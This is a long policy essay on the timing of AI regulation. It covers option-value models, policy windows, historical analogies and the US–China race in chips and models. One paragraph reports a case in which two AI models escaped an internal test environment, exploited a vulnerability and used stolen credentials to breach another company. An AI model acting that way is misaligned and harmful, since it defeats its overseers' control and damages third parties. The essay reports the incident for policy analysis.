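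A lawmaker does not have to believe in permanent lock-in to accept the entrenchment version. A market structure that would last 20 years is already a reason to act before it settles. The evidence for entrenchment on that scale is also much better, since it comes from existing companies and institutions, whereas permanent lock-in depends on technology that nobody has built.

### Why early rules often miss

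David Collingridge described the main difficulty with early rules, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Amodei uses the dilemma to explain Anthropic's past positions. In 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might itself behave dangerously, but it could not tell what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei thought there was a high risk that a law written then would impose pointless requirements and miss the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, because it thought developers should disclose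 their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers could use that information to write more precise rules.

He gives an example from Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules. When the company sets a rigid list of requirements for future models, he writes, minor requirements are very likely to take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times.

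The 95 percent seems to be a rough illustration, and an AI company has an interest in telling stories about wasteful regulation. But Anthropic wrote these rules for itself, knew more about its models than any legislature did, and could change the rules when they failed. A legislature that made the same mistake would have to pass another law. The EU's AI Act may already have this problem, since the Centre for Future Generations lists labour disruption, concentration of power and defence among the issues it doesn't cover. However, some of these gaps, including the one on defence, reflect limits on the EU's powers.

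By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for binding rules because the risks were "clearly here". That is a fair description of cybersecurity, where he could point to what Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had already done. But in the same essay he writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". His proposed tests cover these risks too, so lawmakers would still be writing part of the law ahead of the evidence. He accepts that the dilemma applies to the next stage, where he thinks AI might become as dangerous as nuclear materials, and advises against writing rules for that stage yet.

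### Should lawmakers act now or wait?

Economists analyse such decisions in terms of *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the reasoning in 1974 for the development of natural land. Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam, and the dam is equally likely to be worth $10 million more than the valley or $8 million less. Building now is worth $1 million on average. If the government waits until it knows which is true, it will build only in the good case, which is worth $5 million on average. The extra $4 million is the option value of waiting, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

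Waiting is better here because the government cannot undo the dam but can always build it later. With AI, both action and delay may be irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back, so a rule that postpones publication preserves the choice of whether to publish. But a licensing law that drives small companies out of business may also do permanent damage, which is a reason to postpone the law. Lawmakers therefore have to compare the risk of acting with the risk of waiting.

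This example uses invented numbers to compare acting now with waiting two years. A well-aimed rule is worth 1, and a badly aimed rule or no rule is worth 0. Lawmakers who act now have a 0.4 chance of aiming well. In two years they would have a 0.7 chance, but only if the window were still open.

If the window has a 30 percent chance of closing each year, its chance of staying open for two years is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Waiting is then worth 0.49 × 0.7, or 0.34, which is less than the 0.4 from acting now, so lawmakers should act now. If the chance of closing is 15 percent a year, waiting is worth 0.51 and they should wait. The two choices are worth the same at about 24 percent a year, when the window has an even chance of closing within two and a half years.

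Many versions of the argument imply a slower rate than this. If Šucha's window of three to five years means an even chance of closing within four, the rate is about 16 percent a year. With these numbers, lawmakers facing that window should wait two years before passing a rule they could not change.

The result is different if lawmakers can revise the rule. Suppose that if the window is still open after two years, they can use what they have learned to raise the chance of a well-aimed rule from 0.4 to 0.7. If the window has closed, they keep the rule they have. The table shows the value of each choice.

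| Chance of closing each year | Wait two years | Act now, no revision | Act now, even chance of being able to revise | Act now, free to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 15% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 24% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

If lawmakers are free to revise the rule, acting now is better at every rate in the table. If they have only an even chance of being able to revise it, the break-even rate falls from 24 to about 15 percent a year. How easily lawmakers can correct a law may therefore matter as much as when they pass it. They could make correction easier by giving the law an expiry date or letting an agency update the technical tests. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay on lock-in, lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open.

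Revisable rules have a drawback that the table leaves out. A law that is easy to correct is also easy to weaken, and AI companies may have more influence in two years than they have now. This is a problem for the entrenchment version of the argument, in which early rules matter partly because they last. Legislators could compromise by making the regulator and its powers hard to remove but its technical requirements easy to change.

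The model is also sensitive to several other assumptions:

- **Bad rules may do harm.** If a badly aimed rule is worth −0.2 instead of 0, the break-even rate without revision rises from 24 to about 34 percent a year.
- **Lawmakers may learn little by waiting.** They learn partly from the reports that existing laws require, and AI keeps changing while they study it. If waiting raised their chance of aiming well only to 0.5, the break-even rate would fall to about 11 percent.
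- **Early rules may protect people in the meantime.** The model gives no credit for harm that a rule prevents during the first two years.
- **Windows may close gradually.** The model treats the window as fully open or fully closed, but a company's political influence grows over time, and each year of delay may make the same rule a little harder to pass.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the window is to close in a given year, so governments cannot use the calculation to decide when to act. But it does show that a short window is not enough to justify a permanent rule. The case for one also requires that lawmakers already know enough to write it well, or that they would learn little by waiting.

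### Could this be the most important time in history?

The critical window argument compares the next few years with the years soon after them, but some philosophers have made a much larger claim. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. People who hold this view usually believe either that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now or that AI will soon allow someone to lock in their values.

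MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tests a precise version of the claim. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing them for later. This measure is close to leverage, and it takes knowledge into account, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of history but had no way of knowing it would not count as influential.

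His first argument begins with a *prior*, the probability someone should give a claim before looking at the specific evidence. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. To raise this to one in ten, a person would need evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. He estimates that this ratio is only about three for a typical positive result from a randomised trial. The case for a hinge of history rests on informal arguments, so he thinks anyone who finds it convincing has probably made a mistake.

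He also suspects that people overrate the importance of what is happening around them. He cites Li Si, an adviser in ancient China who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other states at once because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is awkward for a sceptic because Li Si was right that the moment mattered. Qin did unify China, and although its dynasty fell within about 15 years, the system of imperial rule it created lasted for most of the next two millennia.

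Toby Ord, another philosopher, disputed the prior in the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* An event such as extinction or permanent lock-in can happen in a later period only if it has not already happened, so Ord gives earlier periods a higher probability. A standard rule for events that have not yet happened would give this century a chance of about one in 2,000, because humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the rule counts people instead of years, the chance rises to about one in 20, because about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Evidence about twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would then raise the probability to one in ten.

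MacAskill answered that the same rule would give the first person who ever lived a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that person knew that billions would follow. Ord replied that he meant the rule for events that prevent later ones, and would not normally use it for qualities like strength. He also thought MacAskill's prior implied an implausibly small chance of extinction or lock-in next century. Ord's approach suits the critical window argument better, because a closing window is also an event that prevents later ones. But it gives only the probability of a decisive event, and people may be unable to influence that event.

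Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds another problem with the prior. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive and have an enormous future, but many people call this period a hinge because humanity might not survive. If there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, the prior chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000. This is vastly higher than MacAskill's figures but still low. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence more than 8,000 times as likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

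MacAskill thinks the best argument that we live at the hinge of history is the present rate of economic growth. If the world economy grew by even 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth cannot continue at this rate, so people today live in an unusual period, when they are more likely to invent a technology that decides the future. But he adds that the same would be about equally true of any time in the next few centuries. The argument therefore gives a government no reason to act in 2027 rather than 2050.

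The argument from low priors has little force against the critical window argument, because a legislature is not choosing between itself and people who will live in a million years. MacAskill's other argument, that later generations know more, is more relevant. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and could have done little about threats to humanity's survival. Even in 1970, nobody had developed the idea of a nuclear winter. If people today have a 60 percent chance of using some resources well and people later would have an 80 percent chance, MacAskill thinks people today should be willing to give up a fifth of the possible benefit to pass the resources on. The same reasoning can favour waiting in the calculation above.

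Mogensen objects that MacAskill never clearly distinguishes investing for later from acting now. He also points out that past people shaped the opportunities of everyone after them, which makes it strange to call them less influential. The objection is especially strong in politics, since a legislature cannot save its influence for later. If it waits, its successors may understand AI better but have less power over the companies that build it.

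MacAskill now puts more weight on the near future than he used to. In 2019 he estimated a 0.1 to 1 percent probability that this is the most influential time ever. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, observed that he has since turned much of his work towards AGI. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, he estimated that events this century would remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be. The two estimates measure different things, and both are personal judgements. Neither implies that the next five years matter more than the decades that follow.

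## Do political openings for regulation close for good, or come back?

In the attention version of the argument, governments can pass strong AI rules only while the public and politicians care enough, so they should act before interest fades. Openings for regulation have often come back in the past. But the rules that passed later were sometimes much weaker than what reformers first wanted, and the wait could be dangerous.

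### What opens a policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon published the standard account of these openings in 1984. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes his three "streams", which run mostly separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix, often because of an accident or crisis. In the policy stream, experts develop proposals and work out whether they are practical. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. When all three come together, a *policy window* opens, usually briefly, and a proposal that had no chance a year earlier can become law.

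Kingdon compared policy windows to the launch windows of space missions, according to *Policy Windows*. A crew that misses its launch has to wait until the planets line up again. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, quotes him as saying that people who miss a policy window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". So windows reopen in the theory that made the metaphor popular. But lawmakers who miss a chance to regulate AI may later face more capable systems and richer companies, while a delayed space mission can still aim at the same planet.

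Windows can also close before a legislature can act. After a mass shooting in the United States, support for stricter gun laws can rise by up to 20 percent, but public interest generally fades within a month. Even strong and lasting support may not be enough. More than 90 percent of Americans have supported background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has not required them.

Later researchers therefore divided Kingdon's window in two. An *agenda window* is a chance to get politicians to take up a problem, while a *decision window* is a chance to get a law passed. The second depends much more on votes, party discipline and vetoes. Signé also reports Thomas Birkland's finding that shocks do not automatically open either kind. A shock is more likely to matter if the public already cares about the subject, the cause and the harm are clear, and organised groups are ready to use it.

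### The opening after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and organisations worried about frontier AI spent the next two years trying to turn the attention it drew into law. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) concluded that the opening had been too small for advocates' ambitions. California's safety bill, SB 1047, had failed. President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger, and President Trump revoked it the following month. The EU had passed its AI Act, but doing so had used up much political goodwill.

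Leicht blames the timing of the opening, which came before AI had done much large-scale harm, so advocates had to ask for rules on systems that did not exist yet. Such rules create paperwork and reporting immediately, while their benefits come later and are hard to see. Advocates also had to describe the dangers vividly to get attention. Some policymakers came to believe that AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent threat than the evidence supported. When later studies found only limited risk, the advocates lost credibility they might need for a better-founded warning.

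He also argues that a failed attempt can make the next one harder. After SB 1047, its opponents knew each other and knew which attacks worked, so they could organise faster the next time. In his view, the best use of a first opening is to create institutions such as the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. These institutions provoke little opposition when founded and can build expertise and trust before the next opening.

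This advice depends on there being another opening. Leicht accepts that people who believed they had only one chance should, if anything, have pushed harder. He expects more chances because AI will probably cause medium-sized harms, each of which would draw attention back to the problem, before it causes very large ones. He concedes that his argument would be weaker if AI became dangerous suddenly and without warning.

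California's next chance to pass an AI safety law came within a year. In 2025 the state passed SB 53, a transparency law, and New York passed a similar one. This was faster than Leicht's picture of a hardened opposition would suggest. But SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and would have let the state sue them over serious harm.

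### Why 2026 looked different

By June 2026, Amodei thought that visible risks and a public backlash had made policymakers unusually open to acting. His description fits Kingdon's three streams well. Claude Mythos Preview had made the problem easy to see by showing that frontier models could threaten banks and infrastructure. The backlash created political will, and Anthropic offered a proposal by publishing draft legislation on testing alongside his essay.

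Amodei had a stake in this opening. According to TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. Congress was also negotiating a deal that would override state AI laws in exchange for legislation on online safety. In its own draft, Anthropic asked Congress not to override state laws on catastrophic risk unless a federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals. Telling politicians that the moment has come can also help bring it about, so Amodei's claim needs other evidence.

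Some arrived the next month. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment. The models found an unknown vulnerability that gave them access to the open internet, then used stolen credentials to breach another company's systems (Fortune, 2026). Soon afterwards, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal for tools to slow AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that they did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing. The breach met two of Birkland's conditions because its cause was fairly clear and an organised group was ready to respond.

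But public concern may not lead to the laws Amodei wants. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced Congress when people discussed AI's economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics. Much of the backlash in 2026 was economic, and Amodei sees hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties. Politicians could respond by subsidising electricity bills or protecting jobs, and then move on without requiring safety tests.

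The opening in 2026 was also hard to predict. In March, Chatham House still described AI as a peripheral concern to decision-makers, though it expected this to change within two years. Amodei thought it had changed within three months. Advocates who cannot predict when the next opening will come have good reason to keep a bill ready, but little basis for saying the current opening is the last.

### Does global agreement need a crisis?

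Chatham House expects the most important opening for global agreements to follow a disaster. Such agreements would have to include both the United States and China, and Chatham House considers binding ones close to impossible at present, because Washington has no incentive to constrain its own industry and Beijing cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights. A crisis, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets or a developer losing control of a system, could make inaction more damaging than cooperation.

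It supports this with three earlier crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international bank rules and a permanent body to monitor financial stability. In 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then strengthened its national response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to little international governance. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts and also led to little lasting international governance.

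The pandemic, the deadliest of these crises, produced some of the weakest results. Chatham House attributes this to the kind of harm and to what governments already had in place. The financial crisis hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks already had the power to act. During the pandemic, governments disputed the origin of the virus and blamed each other, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

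An AI crisis might easily resemble the pandemic more. If a model from one American company caused the damage, China would have someone to blame, and investigators might struggle to establish what the model had done. No international body has powers over AI comparable to those of central banks over money. The crisis thesis is therefore mostly an argument for preparing now, and Chatham House has a long list of preparations:

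- **Draft treaties.** Diplomats would agree on the scope and main duties in advance, and leave separate parts that governments could adapt to the crisis.
- **Red lines and emergency powers.** Governments would define which events count as a crisis and what officials may then do, subject to review by courts.
- **A stronger role for AI safety institutes.** They would have formal duties in a crisis, as well as money and teams that could work across borders.
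- **Ways to stop a system.** Developers would build shutdown tools and automatic cut-offs into their models beforehand.
- **Lines of communication.** Rival governments would set up emergency channels like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, and companies would agree on how to share information about failures.

Poorer countries would also need help to take part. After the financial crisis, rich countries wrote most of the new rules, and others had to accept them.

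Almost all of these preparations would be useful even if no crisis came. The thesis is weaker in claiming that a crisis may be necessary. Chatham House compared responses to three crises, which can help explain why some crises lead to rules but not whether rules need a crisis. The claim is also about the whole world, and a group of democracies could agree on common tests without waiting for China, so a deadlock between the two largest AI powers would not by itself stop them.

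### After the Baruch Plan failed

A famous missed opening for controlling a dangerous technology came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It proposed to give them up in stages if an international authority took control of all dangerous nuclear activity. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

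The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The number of warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959 (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons by the end of 1964.

Governments got further chances to control nuclear weapons. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Ten months later they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1968, after China's test raised fears that many more countries would follow, governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and members that had them promised to pursue disarmament. The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited some American and Soviet weapons,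 and ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* credits them with preparing the way for later cuts.

None of these treaties did what Baruch had proposed. Testing continued underground, and the countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them. International ownership of the technology has never again been a serious prospect. If 1946 was a real chance to achieve it, waiting has meant decades of living with the risk of nuclear war, which remains today.

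The Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, probably wasn't a real chance for regulation. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough, and they think better policymaking would not have saved it. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and he would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to his country's survival. Many American officials saw no hurry either, and one war plan assumed that the US nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. By mid-1946, the US government was continuing the talks only for propaganda.

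Waiting even removed some obstacles. Maurer (2018) explains that in the 1940s nobody knew how to monitor the whole earth for nuclear tests, and that workable arms control needed new technology. The two sides also became more equal. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military power among the changes that might have made a deal possible, because each side could then have given up something similar. A country with a large lead has more to offer in a negotiation, but its rival may have more to fear from freezing the current situation. Democracies could face the same problem if they tried to negotiate with China from a commanding lead in AI.

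In 1947 the US defence secretary, James Forrestal, called the time before any rival could attack with nuclear weapons "our years of opportunity". Several generals and writers saw the closing window as a reason to use force against the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. According to a member of the audience at one of his speeches, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that a far more devastating war was certain unless force was used. That war has not happened in the 77 years since the Soviet test, although it came close. A government that had accepted Russell's argument could have killed millions of people to prevent a war that might never have happened.

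*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that AI researchers have mostly drawn cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan. Openings for AI agreements may not return as nuclear ones did. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, and they see no similar point for AI. AI rivals might therefore always gain from moving further ahead, rather than settling for rough equality as nuclear rivals could. AI development is also harder to verify than nuclear tests.

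### When governments acted early on ozone

Governments sometimes act before most of the harm has happened. In 1974, scientists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported an ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. Most of the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

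The ozone hole was a shock of the kind Kingdon described, so the treaty did not come from foresight alone. Ozone depletion was also an easier problem than AI, because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and chemical firms could develop substitutes and profit from selling them. The thirteen years between the first warning and the treaty still did harm, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and the ozone layer will take longer to recover over Antarctica than elsewhere.

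The first version of the Montreal Protocol required countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by only about half, but it also committed them to regular reviews of the science. Within five years they had agreed to stop production almost completely. Because they had already arranged to meet again, they did not have to wait for another political opening. Chatham House describes how an American-led draft on HFCs, a related group of gases, was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. No sudden disaster forced that agreement, which is evidence against the idea that global rules need one. For AI, a modest first law with scheduled reviews might achieve more than an ambitious bill that has to pass in one attempt.

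### Is the window always "the next few years"?

A sceptic may object that people who warn of a closing window announce a new deadline whenever the old one passes. Several warnings about AI since 2023 have included dates, so they can be checked.

| Source | Made in | Claim and deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | Real risks from cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction might come within 2–3 years | The cyber risk arrived. In June 2026 Amodei still expected the biological risk to come later |
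| Lazar and Pascal | 2024 | AI developers expect AGI in two to five years | Still open |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Governments should act within 18 months, by the end of April 2026 | Expired. Several US states had passed transparency laws, but Congress had not required safety tests |
| Amodei | February 2025 | "Country of geniuses" possibly in 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | The earliest date has almost passed |
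| Šucha | 2025 | Democracies have until 2030 | Still open |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Decisions made in 2026 will determine whether democracies lock in their lead | The year is almost over, but the result is not known |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI is likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two | Still open |

Only two of the seven deadlines have fully run out, so the record is shorter than the objection implies. Anthropic issued both, in 2023 and October 2024, and its May 2026 deadline will run out at the end of the year. The 2023 warning was right about cyberattacks. Outsiders can test that warning because Anthropic was predicting what AI would be able to do. The 2024 deadline is much harder to prove wrong because Anthropic was saying when governments should act.

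The 18-month deadline comes from Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, in which the company wrote that "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". Two months after the deadline expired, Anthropic's chief executive was describing a new window of opportunity. This seems to count against the original warning, at least as a claim about politics, since politicians had become more willing to act. The warning was more accurate about technology, because by June a model that posed serious cyber risks already existed, and Congress had lost the chance to put rules in place beforehand.

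Missing a deadline can remove options without causing a visible disaster. A government that fails to require tests before a dangerous model exists may see nothing go wrong that month, but it has lost the chance to prevent the first release. If the developer has also published the model's weights, the loss is permanent. This argument is reasonable, but defenders of any deadline could use it to dismiss criticism, because they can always say that the loss was invisible.

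A quiet period after a missed deadline is only weak evidence that the deadline wasn't real, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sceptic thinks a series of deadlines is as likely to be real as not, and that missing a real one has a 10 percent chance of causing a visible disaster within a year. After one quiet year, the probability that the deadlines are real falls from 50 to 47 percent. After three missed deadlines without a disaster, it is 42 percent.

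The sceptic would learn more by checking whether any options were lost. Suppose an investigator would find a loss after 80 percent of missed real deadlines and wrongly report one after 10 percent of false deadlines. If the sceptic starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the deadline was real, that probability should fall to 18 percent if the investigator finds no loss and rise to 89 percent if the investigator finds one.

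To make such a check possible, people who announce a deadline would have to say which option will disappear. Afterwards, investigators could ask whether governments can still pass the same rule, and whether it would work less well or cost more. They could count how many developers can train a model of the dangerous kind and how many such models anyone can download. They could also compare votes for similar bills, and what companies spent opposing them, before and after the date. If none of these had changed much, the deadline was probably a false alarm.

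On this test, the April 2026 deadline was partly real. Governments lost the chance to regulate before models posed serious cyber risks, but they could still pass a testing law, and doing so may have become easier. Anthropic had warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". The American oversight system that Görgen described, which officials built over one summer without a vote in any legislature, somewhat resembles that prediction. But in 2024 the company mainly asked for transparency and better safety incentives, and Amodei now says that transparency is not enough. Meeting the deadline would have given lawmakers better information, but they would still have needed another law by 2026.

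## How long can democracies keep their lead in chips and models?

Democracies have a much larger lead over China in chips than in models. Companies in democratic countries make the great majority of the world's AI computing power, and China is unlikely to catch up before 2030. The best American models are only about four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and Chinese developers can narrow that gap by training on American models' outputs.

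### Who makes an AI chip

An AI chip combines processors, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processors busy. No single country handles every step of making one. The comparisons with China in this table come from Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's chip plans.

| Step | What it involves | Leading companies | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
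| Design | Laying out the circuits | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (United States) | Huawei's flagship has about half the processing power of an Nvidia chip from 2022 |
| Lithography | Printing the circuits on silicon with light | ASML (Netherlands) | Cannot buy the most advanced machines, and probably won't build its own until after 2030 |
| Fabrication | Turning silicon wafers into processors | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC |
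| Memory | Making and stacking memory chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in volume |

Lithography is probably the hardest step to copy. ASML is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest circuits. SMIC has to use older machines and print the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Huawei can partly compensate by making its processors larger, but larger processors are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of processors the size of a smartphone chip were usable, only 12 percent would be usable at close to the largest possible size.

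In 2026, memory limits Huawei's AI chip production even more than lithography does. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before American restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, of which only about 240,000 will contain high-bandwidth memory made in China and half will use a slower type.

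### How export controls work

The United States restricts several of these steps. Since October 2022 it has banned sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's 2020 A100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. It also stops foreign factories such as TSMC's from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how Washington worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines and, in 2026, limited foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

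A ban on chips reduces the compute China has today, while a ban on chipmaking machines reduces how many chips it can make for years afterwards. Neither ban is fully effective. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. Writing in May, Anthropic said the law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

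American policy has also changed direction. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a much more powerful chip than any previously allowed. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. Sales seem to have been small, since Nvidia's chief executive said in May that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast. On 16 November 2026 Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

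### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In *2028*, Anthropic describes two possible worlds and attributes the difference between them mainly to what American policymakers do in 2026.

In the first scenario, democracies stop most chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres to Chinese companies, tighten the rules on chipmaking machines and disrupt distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. If an American company then releases a model that is as big an advance as Claude Mythos Preview was, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies have few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts more countries to the American side, which enlarges the market for American AI and strengthens the lead. Democracies have time to set rules for the technology, and the United States can bargain with China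 from a stronger position.

In the second scenario, policymakers leave the loopholes open or loosen the controls. China's chip industry is still weak, but its models are only a few months behind. Beijing makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster across the economy and the armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and run cheap, adequate models on older chips. China can spare those chips because it meets its own needs with American ones bought, smuggled or rented abroad. Its military hackers gain access to more of the infrastructure in the United States and most other countries.

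The model gap in the second scenario is close to the one that existed when Anthropic published the paper. Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". A lead of 12 to 24 months would therefore be new, although much of the paper is about defending an existing advantage. The two scenarios also leave out mixed outcomes. The US government might tighten every control while Chinese models stay six months behind, or do little while the gap widens because American companies speed up.

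### Where the compute figures come from

Anthropic writes that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. These numbers match the higher of McGuire's two forecasts, in which he deliberately assumed that Huawei would make twice as many chips as in his median case. Under the median assumptions, Huawei's share is less than 3 percent in 2026 and about 1 percent in 2027.

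Epoch AI's own estimate for 2026 is almost the same. Measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. At the extreme of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure is 6 percent. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese companies could supply that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11 percent.

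But Huawei's output understates China's compute, because Chinese developers also use chips from other Chinese companies and Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, smuggled in or rent abroad. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025, against China's 4.6 million. That is a threefold lead in numbers and a larger one in computing power, because American chips are better. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China about 15 percent of the world's compute and other countries 10 percent, which leaves the United States with about 75 percent, or five times China's share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but this is reliable only to within a factor of ten because outsiders don't know how much compute Chinese companies smuggle or rent.

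Anthropic's other figure is a forecast that the United States could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. Anthropic attributes it to "one study", which its text does not name. If the present ratio is about five to one, tighter controls would have to roughly double it to reach that level.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most careful measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI uses the results of many models on many tasks to estimate each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ. The model's chance of success on a task is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>), so it has an even chance when θ and δ are equal. CAISI then finds when an American model first had the same ability as the Chinese model being assessed.

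By this method, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Each additional 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

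On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so developers were less likely to have trained on the answers. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper, though, in which the company acknowledges a longer lag of about three to six months.

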